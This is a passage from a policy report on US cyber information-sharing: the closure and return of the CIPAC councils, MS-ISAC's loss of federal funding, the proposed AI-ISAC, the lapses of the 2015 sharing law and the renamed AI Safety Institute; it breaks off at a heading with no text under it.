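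CIPAC's founding notice contains no shield against lawsuits or regulators, though later charters may have added one. The notice exempts the council from FACA and mentions separate laws that protect sensitive infrastructure information. As it describes section 871, the secretary may exempt a committee from FACA, which is a much narrower power than granting immunity. Much of what companies called a liability shield was probably confidentiality, which ANCHOR-CI has restored.

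Keeping their disclosures from the public may not be enough for companies, though. The government councils of 2006 included regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A company that admitted a weakness in a joint meeting might be admitting it to the agency that could penalize it. The former official told CyberScoop in January that liability was one of the last unresolved issues in the draft. Because companies can stay quiet, their belief that they have lost a protection could hold back the councils even if it is partly mistaken.

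### What has happened since July

There appears to be no public count of how many councils have met under ANCHOR-CI. CISA was still setting up the new structure on September 10, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

Meanwhile, CISA has been talking to companies directly. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reports that CISA chose about 100 companies for a first round because they appeared on two lists. One list contained the companies that matter most to the economy, public health and safety, and national defense. The other came from five or six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value. The talks have included assessments of whether the companies could isolate their systems during an attack and recover afterward.

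This is technical work, and talks with one company at a time don't need a council, but they can't do everything a council does. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that a conversation with a port operator should lead to others with its energy and telecommunications providers. Once those companies need to plan together, the agency again faces the problem that CIPAC was set up to solve.

### Why the government closed CIPAC

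According to Smart Cities Dive, the administration gave little explanation for shutting CIPAC beyond vague statements that it was too inflexible for modern threats.

The complaint that the councils were inflexible had some merit. The former official told CyberScoop that each new council needed its own charter and the secretary's approval, which made broad conversations slow to arrange. But the founding notice let members meet in any combination of subgroups and form informal working groups, so the rigidity may have developed later. Inflexibility was a reason to amend the charter, or to have a replacement ready before closing the old body, but the department did neither.

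A general cut fits the timing much better. The department published its list three weeks after the president's order, and the other bodies on it had little in common with CIPAC except that a secretary could end them. But CIPAC had survived Trump's 2019 order to cut such committees, so a general cut ends a body only if someone puts it on the list.

Distrust of CISA may have made that easier. MeriTalk reports that the agency lost about a third of its staff in the administration's first year. But distrust is less convincing as the main cause, because the list also included panels on tribal affairs and academic partnerships, which had no obvious connection to CISA. The administration also later gave CISA more control over the councils than it had ever had, though by then the department had a new secretary.

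The lack of a statute made the closure possible more than it caused it. Afterward, some members of Congress wanted to write CIPAC into the renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law, while others wanted to revive it sooner, according to Hogan Lovells.

CIPAC also had few defenders outside the industries it served, probably in part because its meetings were private. Under its rules, officials could often do no more after a meeting than issue a press release or repeat comments without naming the speaker, so voters and new secretaries could see little of what it did. Its industry supporters were powerful, but many operators felt blindsided by the decision and organized only afterward.

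Most likely, officials looking for committees to cut treated CIPAC as one more advisory panel, and nobody with enough influence corrected them in time. This is an inference from the list and from CISA's quick attempt to recover the same powers. No public account from inside the secretary's office confirms it.

### Why it came back

CyberScoop credited ANCHOR-CI to the new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, in its story on the unveiling. A source told the outlet that Mullin sympathized with operators who felt abandoned under Noem and was determined to repair the relationship with them.

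Mullin's arrival may explain why the replacement was approved, but it doesn't explain why the department planned one, because a draft was already awaiting approval from Noem's office in January 2026. Smart Cities Dive attributes the delay after that to turmoil in the department's leadership.

Pressure from industry probably explains more of it. Trade groups complained to Congress, and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, promised to raise the matter with the administration. In January an executive of the American Public Power Association urged the government to finish the replacement quickly. Companies also had information that the department wanted and the government could not easily get elsewhere, which gave them leverage that members of an ordinary advisory panel rarely have. The oil and gas sector used that leverage when it withheld its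 findings.

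## Why have most information sharing centers outlasted the governments that backed them?

In 2025 the oil and gas companies could stop sharing their findings because the findings belonged to them. Most information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) similarly belong to their members, who run and pay for them, so there is little for a new government to close. The center for state and local governments, MS-ISAC, relied on federal money instead. It lost that money in 2025, and by June 2026 it had also lost about 70% of its members.

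### From Clinton's directive to Obama's order

President Clinton signed PDD-63, the directive behind the ISACs, on May 22, 1998. In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), he set a goal of protecting the country's critical infrastructure from deliberate attack within five years. He preferred that companies take part voluntarily and reserved regulation for material market failures. Officials were to spend six to twelve months consulting infrastructure owners to "encourage the creation of a private sector sharing and analysis center", but nobody was required to build one.

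The directive describes a single center, but the sectors built their own. Some adapted existing organizations. For example, the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications became the telecommunications ISAC in early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications.

Clinton also created new government bodies, which later presidents could reorganize. The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center, which issued the government's warnings, ended up in the Department of Homeland Security. OODA Loop reported that the Bush administration then prepared to rewrite PDD-63 as a homeland security directive. Privately owned ISACs did not have to change their owners or budgets as a result.

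Obama widened the model. The White House's *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015) required the secretary of homeland security to encourage sharing organizations, for-profit or nonprofit, built around a region, a particular threat or any other common interest. Even the second Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI, five months after it began cutting MS-ISAC's funding.

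For most of their history, the ISACs have not had to survive a hostile government, because each new administration liked the idea. The National Council of ISACs reports that most centers have existed for at least ten years, but this slightly overstates how well they last, because a survey of today's centers leaves out any that closed. Kaufman's count of federal agencies had a similar flaw.

### How a warning travels

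An ISAC's work has four steps, which NSTAC lists as gathering, analyzing, sanitizing and disseminating information.

Suppose a county employee opens an attachment that installs ransomware. The county sends its ISAC the file and the internet address that the malicious program contacted. Analysts compare these with other reports to see whether the attack is new or part of a campaign. They then remove the county's name from the report, along with any detail that would let a reader guess it. The remaining details are mostly technical: a digital fingerprint of the file, the address to block, and the way the attacker got in. Other members can add these to their own defenses without learning who the victim was.

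The alert goes out with a label that sets how far it may travel. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main levels:

- Red: only for the individuals who receive it.
- Amber: for the recipient's organization and, unless the sender says otherwise, its clients.
- Green: for the wider security community, but not the public.
- Clear: for anyone.

WaterISAC, the water sector's center, put the clear label on its July 2026 notice about ANCHOR-CI so that members could forward it freely. Members follow these labels by convention rather than law, mainly because a member who ignores them may lose the others' trust.

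A center can also warn members who have reported nothing. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, describes an example in *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community*. On March 3, 2026, days after the conflict in Iran began, MS-ISAC held a call with nearly 3,700 participants. The next day its staff looked for state and local networks that Iran-linked hackers might attack, and notified 57 organizations in under an hour.

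According to the Office of Justice Programs abstract of PDD-63, the ISAC was supposed to pass what it learned to the FBI's center as well as to industry. A government that stops supporting an ISAC therefore saves money but risks losing a source of warnings.

### Who runs four of the centers, and who pays

| Center | Who runs it | Who pays | Dependence on federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services (FS-ISAC) | A nonprofit that belongs to its members | Members, through fees | Low |
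| Electricity (E-ISAC) | NERC, the grid reliability organization | The power industry, through the charges that fund NERC | Low, but federal regulators approve NERC's budget |
| Water (WaterISAC) | A nonprofit that the water sector runs | Mainly utilities, through dues | Low |
| State and local governments (MS-ISAC) | CIS | The federal government until 2025, now mainly members | High until September 2025 |

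The electricity center has the most unusual arrangement. Power companies can choose whether to share information with it, but the charges that support NERC are compulsory, so the center doesn't lose income when a company stops taking part. But NERC also enforces reliability rules, so companies will report their weaknesses only if they trust it to keep the reports away from its enforcement staff.

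MS-ISAC differs from the other three because its members are governments. A bank or a water utility can pass the cost of security on to its customers, but the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources* points out that state and local governments can't raise rates in the same way. Federal support let them join for free.

New York State, though, launched MS-ISAC without federal money in 2003. The state ran and paid for the center, and participation soon grew from one state to ten, according to Inside Cybersecurity. The federal agreement followed in 2004 and lasted 21 years, through three changes of party in the White House, before ending eight months after a fourth. Because the agreement had survived the earlier changes, the center had little reason to plan for losing it.

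### The 2025 cuts

MS-ISAC started 2025 with a federal agreement worth $48.5 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. In February, a month after President Trump took office, his administration withdrew about $1 million that supported the center's elections group. In March it canceled another $10 million for work it called redundant and no longer in line with the Department of Homeland Security's priorities. In August it barred state and local governments from spending federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership. The rest of the agreement expired on September 30.

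StateScoop puts the March cut at about $8.5 million. *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), from the National Association of Counties (NACo), gives $10 million and describes that as about half of MS-ISAC's budget, but $10 million is only about a fifth of $48.5 million. The agreement probably also paid for services outside the core operating budget, such as the intrusion sensors that CIS monitored for governments. On Cybersecurity Dive's figures, the quiet expiry in September removed about $37 million a year, far more than the March cut.

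The March cut affected outreach, the annual meeting and some threat intelligence work. CIS covered the gap with about $1 million a month. It could afford to because it also sells security products and had income that didn't depend on the grant. Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice president at MS-ISAC, told county officials that the alternative was to stop the work completely and restructure.

The government's reasons remain unclear. John Gilligan, the chief executive of CIS, blamed a rushed spending review in which Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency relied on AI. By his account, he sent CISA's leaders a detailed rebuttal and never heard back. CISA described the change as a move toward "shared responsibility nationwide" and pointed to its own free services, such as vulnerability scans and phishing assessments. But one of its employees told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing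 new" coming soon to replace what MS-ISAC had provided for free.

The government later softened the ban on using grants. In July 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants, said that recipients could buy individual services from membership organizations. It still excluded membership fees that bundle several services, because it couldn't tell whether the price was reasonable, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). CIS has since announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that grants can pay for membership too. Federal money can therefore reach the center again, but only when a state or local government chooses to spend it there. In June, GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) covered a bill from Senator Mark Warner that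 would bring back direct funding.

### Who stayed after membership stopped being free

Organizations with annual budgets under $25 million had to pay $1,495 a year from October 2025, $500 more than the fee CIS had set earlier that year. Fees in the four higher tiers rose by between $1,500 and $12,495. A state could also buy a membership covering all its local governments.

On the day the federal money ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By June 2026 it had 5,618, or 30% of that number, according to a later Cybersecurity Dive report:

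| Members in June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| States | 21 |
| Territories | 2 |
| Local bodies with their own membership | About 2,700 |
| Organizations covered by 15 statewide memberships | 2,895 |

Gilligan called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success", given how little notice they had, and said the result was close to CIS's projections. By November a sixteenth state had a statewide membership.

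CIS's own publicity gives a more favorable picture, but it counts eligibility, which is a poor measure of use. In *Standing Strong Together*, CIS says that statewide deals make more than 25,000 local bodies eligible for membership. Texas's deal alone covers more than 6,000 organizations, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*, which is more than the center's entire membership in June.

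Washington State gave up its membership because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programs and deciding that membership wasn't worth the price. Connecticut found the money but wasn't sure it could keep paying, and Virginia scaled down its agreement.

These decisions bear on the government's claim that the services were redundant. Gilligan argued that local governments' willingness to spend scarce money on membership proved they were not. That is fair evidence in the case of the members who stayed. The departures are harder to interpret, because a town may leave either because it can't afford the service or because it doesn't need it. Kentucky's explanation supports the government's claim, but Washington's does not.

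MS-ISAC's technical work shrank much less than its membership. CIS cut the center's staff and automated some tasks, such as onboarding new members. But in June 2026 the center was still collecting data from roughly 400,000 devices with security software, thousands of users of its domain-blocking service and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors. Each number had fallen only slightly. One likely reason is that many members who left had used few of the services.

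In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, CIS concluded that the effect on its threat intelligence was "minimal overall and in some aspects actually positive". CIS sells memberships, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and Gilligan had conceded before the change that quality might drop a little. Still, the data figures support it. Most of MS-ISAC's technical work survived the loss of federal money, but thousands of the places it used to protect lost access to the results.

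### The elections center

The Elections Infrastructure ISAC (EI-ISAC), which CIS ran alongside MS-ISAC, served American election offices. The February 2025 cut was small, but it effectively shut the group down. In April, Route Fifty's *Cyber info-sharing looks to 'weather this storm' of lost federal funding* (2025) quoted an MS-ISAC official as saying both centers were going through a "transition".

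MS-ISAC found enough paying members to continue after the transition, while EI-ISAC, the free center dedicated to elections, survives mostly in name. CIS still lists EI-ISAC on its website and restated its commitment to election officials in *Beyond Federal Funding* (2025). But EI-ISAC's old registration page, now titled *MS-ISAC Membership*, offers paid membership in MS-ISAC, through which election offices can still buy general cybersecurity help.

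The two centers make a useful comparison because they had the same operator and lost funding from the same government within weeks of each other. The comparison is imperfect, though, since MS-ISAC was older and far larger, and CIS chose to put its emergency money into that center.

### What member funding buys, and what it costs

Having many funders makes a sudden collapse less likely, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the money a center should expect to lose. For example, a hypothetical center with 20 equal funders, each with an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, loses 10% of its income that year on average. A center with a single funder and the same 10% risk has the same average loss, but it has a one in ten chance of losing everything. The first center has about a 1 in 140,000 chance of losing half its income or more.

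That tiny figure holds only if funders decide independently, and real ones don't. States and localities were under financial pressure at the same time in 2025 and 2026, and many had already passed their budgets when the new fees arrived. Statewide memberships also bring back some of the old concentration. They covered just over half of MS-ISAC's members in June 2026, so one governor or legislature can remove hundreds of organizations at once.

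This security burdens small members most. MS-ISAC had 1,592 members in its lowest budget tier in June 2026, and 254 of them received free or discounted memberships. If all the others paid the full $1,495, they would bring in about $2 million a year, far too little to replace the federal agreement. To survive, the center therefore has to keep states and large jurisdictions satisfied, even though towns with no security staff need it most. Robert Beach, the technology chief of Cocoa, Florida, who sat on MS-ISAC's executive committee, expected those under-resourced governments to have the most trouble paying.

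A town that leaves an ISAC loses its alerts and may also find cyber insurance harder to afford, because insurers consider ISAC membership and access to outside help when they decide on coverage. Larger governments can face the same problem, since they have more money but also more demands on it.

In return, CIS has created an interim board to give paying members a stronger voice in decisions, according to *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*. Kizzee said the new model had helped MS-ISAC tailor its services. A center that depends on its members' fees has good reason to listen to them, but less reason to build something that only nonmembers need.

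Fees can't replace the information that the government itself provides. PDD-63 required federal agencies to share threat information with the FBI's center, which would connect to private centers. If a later government lets that connection weaken, an ISAC can keep running, but its members' incident reports can't replace secret intelligence about foreign hackers. CISA said it would keep working with MS-ISAC, so the exchange of information didn't end with the funding, although it was unclear what the new relationship would involve.

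The clearer loss is to the federal government. Beach said that more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence that CISA distributed came from MS-ISAC. He had a stake in the center, and the figure may be too high, but even half that share would leave federal officials dependent on a group they had stopped funding. FEMA has also stopped requiring grant recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a self-assessment that MS-ISAC runs, though FEMA may introduce a replacement. If fewer state and local governments complete the review, federal officials will know less about how well prepared those governments are.

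Member funding explains much of why ISACs last, but MS-ISAC also needed its parent's support before it could collect fees. The parent had enough independent income to fund it from March 2025 until members could begin to pay, and was still providing some subsidies in June 2026. A center with the same members but no such parent might have closed before any fees came in.

### The planned ISAC for AI

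The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about threats to AI security. For example, a developer that caught hackers using its model to break into companies could warn other developers and likely targets. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, the US center that tests AI models, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to establish the AI-ISAC, according to a Cybersecurity Dive report from early 2026.

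Homeland Security was to lead the proposed AI information sharing center. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that the proposal was still "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline that he knew of. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials had not decided how to balance government and industry leadership, and that they wanted to avoid copying what companies already had.

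Duplication was a reasonable worry. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, had argued for using the existing network in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC would gain from that choice, but a hospital that already belongs to a health ISAC may not want a second stream of alerts. Leading AI developers can also exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit.

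There appears to have been no launch by late 2026. Meanwhile the government and companies started several neighboring projects:

- In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. Under the order in the Federal Register (2026), companies would voluntarily help the government find software flaws, check them and decide which to fix first.
- In July the White House announced the resulting group, which brings together AI developers and essential services. It includes developers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story.
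- In August an industry group that includes Nvidia announced plans for its own Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported.
- In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role in it, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

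The clearinghouse's stated job is to find and fix software flaws, which is only part of what an AI-ISAC would do by sharing information about all kinds of threats to AI systems. It also rests only on an executive order. An ISAC that belonged to its members would be harder to close, but the CNAS (2026) account of the Action Plan describes the proposed center as "government-led". If that means an office inside Homeland Security, the AI-ISAC would be as vulnerable as CIPAC, even though it would share the ISAC name with the financial center.

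The choice of funding matters almost as much. Federal money would let the center be free from the first day and quickly attract small utilities, hospitals and open-source developers, but a single canceled agreement could put it in the position MS-ISAC faced in 2025. If the center relied on dues, the largest AI companies could easily sustain it through a change of government, but they would have the most influence over it, and the organizations least able to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks might not join.

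A mix of dues and federal grants looks better than either alone. Dues from large companies could pay for the analysts and the alert system, while grants paid for small members' memberships. If a later government withdrew its share, the center would lose some of its reach but keep its staff and data. But the center would have to charge dues from the start. MS-ISAC had to ask for money from members who had paid nothing for two decades, and most of them left.

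## What happens when the law protecting shared information expires?

Dues can keep an information-sharing center open, but the center has little to pass on unless its members report their weaknesses. A 2015 federal law protects companies that share this information, but Congress gave it an end date, and it lapsed twice between October 2025 and February 2026 despite support in both parties.

### What a company risks by speaking up

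Suppose a power company discovers that hackers could reach its control room through a flaw in its remote-access software. It wants to warn the government and other utilities, including competitors. Its lawyers would worry about:

- Lawsuits. Customers could sue if the warning revealed their personal data. The software's maker could sue if it thought the warning was false and had cost it sales.
- Antitrust claims. Private talks between competitors can look like collusion, especially if several of them then drop the same supplier.
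- Public disclosure. Once an agency holds the warning, a journalist, a rival or a hacker can request it under the Freedom of Information Act.
- Regulation. An agency that enforces security rules could use the warning as evidence that the company broke them.

The antitrust risk was probably small even before 2015. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Justice Department had reached the same view in 2000. But a policy statement doesn't stop a private plaintiff from suing, so cautious lawyers had reason to want a statute.

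### What the 2015 law protects

The 2015 sharing law covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat or a weakness, such as the internet address an attacker uses or a flaw in a program. A defensive measure detects or blocks an attack, as a firewall rule does.

The company must share for a cybersecurity purpose, keep the information secure and respect any limits the sender has set. Before sharing an indicator, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of a hacked computer. The full contents of its hard drive would probably not qualify, but indicators the company extracted from it would.

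A company that meets these conditions gets several protections, which the U.S. Code sets out:

- Permission to share despite other laws. The law overrides conflicting federal and state laws, including privacy laws. It doesn't override contracts, so a nondisclosure agreement with the software's maker could still cause trouble.
- A shield against lawsuits. Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company over the sharing itself. The shield doesn't extend to the weakness, so customers could still sue over a break-in that it allowed.
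- An antitrust exemption. Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other deal with threats. They still may not fix prices, divide up a market, organize a boycott or exchange plans for future competition.
- Secrecy. Agencies must withhold the information from freedom of information requests.
- Limits on regulators. No federal, state or local agency may use the information in an enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, though it may use it to help write cybersecurity rules.
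- Preservation of other rights. The company keeps its trade secret protection and attorney-client privilege.

The lawsuit shield is narrower when a company shares information with the government. It applies only if the company uses the Department of Homeland Security's official channel (which includes a CISA web form, email and an automated feed), communicates with its own federal regulator, or follows up on an indicator it has already shared in one of those ways. A first report made directly to the FBI gets the other protections but not the shield, even if the FBI forwards it to Homeland Security immediately.

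Taking part remains voluntary. The U.S. Code creates no duty to share or to warn anyone, and an agency may not use the law to require sharing as a condition of a grant or contract.

### Four deadlines in 15 months

The law was originally due to expire on September 30, 2025. Congress failed to renew it by then, during the fight over a government shutdown, and companies had no protection for new sharing for six weeks, according to CNAS (2026). Information they had shared earlier stayed protected, because the U.S. Code keeps the law's terms in force for anything done before the law expires.

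A stopgap budget then revived the law until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a spending bill on February 3. (Lawyers call the law "CISA 2015", which is unrelated to the agency's name.) Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* reports that this renewal ran to September 30, 2026, and applied retroactively from the first expiry. Companies that had shared information during the gaps were therefore protected in the end, but they couldn't have counted on that at the time.

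Congress met the September 2026 deadline with another stopgap that extended the law to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries had asked Congress to use the annual defense bill to renew the law through 2035 instead. On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap that would fund the government through March 19, 2027, and extend the law again, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

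The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants any long renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) traces this demand to Paul's anger at the agency CISA for trying to influence online content moderation during the Biden administration. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law that shares its initials. A bill from Peters and another from the House would both rename the law.

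Neither a change of government nor a hostile president explains the lapses. The Trump administration repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for one through 2035. The next change of party may help renewal, because Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027 and Maggie Hassan, the senator likely to succeed Paul as chair, co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

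### Forecasts of harm and observed harm

Most of the evidence that the lapses hurt sharing is prediction. In October 2025 the law firm Morrison Foerster warned clients in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* that sharing carried greater legal and reputational risk, particularly between companies. A year later 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Both had reasons to stress the danger, since law firms advise clients on such risks and the industry groups wanted the protections.

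Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much sharing changed during either lapse. The closest thing to one is a comment from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more.

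His members are a poor test of the law's importance, because they had already decided to share and had built the systems to do it. A company that never started sharing would not be in his group. But his account is evidence against the stronger predictions. It also fits the history of the ISACs, which passed on warnings for 16 years before the law existed.

The effects of the lapses are hard to separate from those of other changes, too. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, but he blamed lower staffing and budgets. In 2025, the oil and gas sector stopped giving the government some of its findings, but that followed the closure of CIPAC.

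Sharing with the Department of Homeland Security had also fallen to an all-time low before the law first expired, according to *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an April 2025 analysis by the law firm Wiley. Wiley's explanations included companies' continuing fear of liability, the narrow range of information the law covers, the large volume of low-value data and how little the government shared in return. A long renewal would not fix most of these problems.

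### The older law with no end date

Some of the protection for reports to the government never lapsed. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information about infrastructure security that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security, as long as the information isn't normally public. The company must include a written statement that it expects protection under the act, or send one soon afterward if it reports orally. An ISAC can submit information on its members' behalf, according to the U.S. Code.

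The U.S. Code (2024) exempts this information from freedom of information requests. If a company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly leaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The 2015 law's main sections on sharing contain no comparable criminal penalty.

The 2002 law is weaker in other ways. It restricts the use of a document but doesn't stop a lawsuit, so a plaintiff who learns the same facts elsewhere can use them. It has no antitrust exemption and doesn't protect a warning from one company to another.

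The PCII program is also slower to use. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a program office must validate each submission, although a properly completed one gets provisional protection immediately. Only trained government employees and contractors with a need to know may see the information. These rules suit a detailed study of a dam's weak points better than an alert that thousands of companies need by the evening. The government can still issue a public warning based on the information, as long as it protects the source.

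A company that sends information under the 2002 law doesn't trigger FACA, the open-meetings law. After CIPAC closed, individual companies could therefore still report weaknesses confidentially, even though the councils could not safely give joint advice.

### An AI developer with a dangerous finding

Suppose an AI developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program used by thousands of hospitals and utilities, then writes working code to exploit it. The developer wants to warn the program's publisher, the hospitals and utilities, the government, and rival developers whose models may soon be able to do the same.

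The flaw and the method of exploiting it both count as cyber threat indicators under the U.S. Code. The protection depends on who receives them:

| Recipient | 2015 law, when in force | 2002 law |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher, rival developers and private operators | Lawsuit shield and antitrust exemption | None |
| CISA, through its official channel | Lawsuit shield, secrecy and limits on regulators | Secrecy and limits on use in civil suits, if the developer attaches the statement |
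| The US center at NIST | Secrecy and limits on regulators, but no lawsuit shield for a first report | Only if the report reaches Homeland Security through an approved route |
| A foreign government's AI institute | None | None |

The order in which a developer contacts agencies therefore matters. It might contact the US center first because the center already tests its models, but the center is part of the Commerce Department. If the developer emails CISA first, it can then discuss the same flaw with the center and keep the lawsuit shield. Reports to the Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse could have the same problem. The president could solve it by designating another department, such as Commerce, to run a second official channel, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

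The last row of the table complicates AI testing because American developers also work with the British institute. The 2015 law doesn't protect warnings to foreign governments, though it doesn't forbid them. It does generally cover foreign companies.

Information about the model itself is harder to classify. A score for how often the model breaks into programs of this kind describes the model's ability rather than a particular flaw. The definition of an indicator includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", so a lawyer could argue that the score qualifies, but the developer couldn't rely on that argument. Full transcripts of the tests might contain too much unrelated material, like the hard drive in the official guidance. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which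 someone copies a model by training another one on its answers.

The developer might also ask its rivals to delay releasing similar models until the publisher has fixed the flaw. This would probably fall outside the antitrust exemption, which covers exchanging threat information and helping each other with defense. An agreement among competitors about release dates looks more like the competitive planning that the law excludes, even if its purpose is safety.

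If the developer had made its discovery in October 2025, neither law would have protected its warnings to other companies. It could still have lawfully told the publisher, as security researchers did long before 2015. Its safest way to warn the operators would have been to report the flaw to CISA under the 2002 law and hope that CISA quickly issued an alert.

### Is an end date worth the uncertainty?

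There is a good case for making Congress reexamine this law. It overrides privacy laws, and its definitions predate AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. An end date forces lawmakers to act on a law they might otherwise leave unexamined for decades.

So far, though, the deadlines have led to little revision. Congress has mostly extended the old text while a dispute about social media held up the bills that would change it. The law also requires reviews that don't put the protections at risk. Inspectors general must report on it every two years, and Congress's audit agency had to examine its privacy safeguards within three years of its passage.

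An end date also removes much of the security that a statute usually gives, because opponents only need to block its renewal instead of getting a repeal through Congress. One committee chair has nearly managed to block a renewal.

Short extensions are a poor compromise because a company deciding whether to build an automated feed to the government needs to know the rules for years ahead. The September 2026 extension gave it ten weeks. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (November 2026) reported that experts consulted by GAO also wanted a long-term renewal. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give Congress time to update it for AI.

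A grace period would help as well. Section 702, which authorizes electronic surveillance of foreigners abroad, expired earlier in 2026, but the program can keep running until its last annual court certification ends in March 2027. The 2015 sharing law protects only what companies shared before it expired. If it also protected new sharing for another year, Congress would still have a deadline, but companies wouldn't lose their protection overnight because of a budget fight.

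## What survived when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed in 2025?

Congress had never passed a statute for the US AI Safety Institute, and on January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order on AI that many people assumed the institute depended on. Yet by May 2026 the same office, under a new name, had agreements to test models from more companies than before. It had also dropped some of the work in its founding plan.

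### Why the institute outlived the order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use, alongside risks to national security. According to NIST (2023), the order assigned it several tasks, including developing guidance on watermarking AI-generated content and benchmarks for auditing what AI systems can do. On November 1, at an AI safety summit in Britain, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new institute within NIST that would be central to this work.

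When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director in February 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* described the institute as supporting the department's duties under the order.

The institute's legal connection to the order was weaker. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the Commerce Department created the institute under powers it already had. The Conference Board, a business research organization, also treats the institute as separate from the order. Revoking the order therefore removed much of the institute's justification but left the institute in place.

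Neither the revocation of Biden's AI order nor the AI order Trump signed three days later closed the institute. Trump's order (Federal Register, 2025) directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify obstacles to American dominance in AI. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever the advisers found. The order did not change agencies' existing legal authority, so the Commerce Department could keep the institute.

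Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary in February, could have closed the institute about as easily as Kristi Noem closed CIPAC. There seems to be no public account of why he didn't, but the institute had two advantages over CIPAC.

First, the institute's supporters had organized before it was threatened, while many of CIPAC's supporters organized only after it was gone. In the previous Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade group had led more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, in asking lawmakers to write the institute into law. Members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so.

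Second, the new administration could use the institute for its own purposes. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested turning it into a single "front door" to the federal government, which would spare companies from dealing with many agencies and state laws. The institute could also measure how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones, a task the administration's AI Action Plan assigned it that July.

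### The cuts of early 2025

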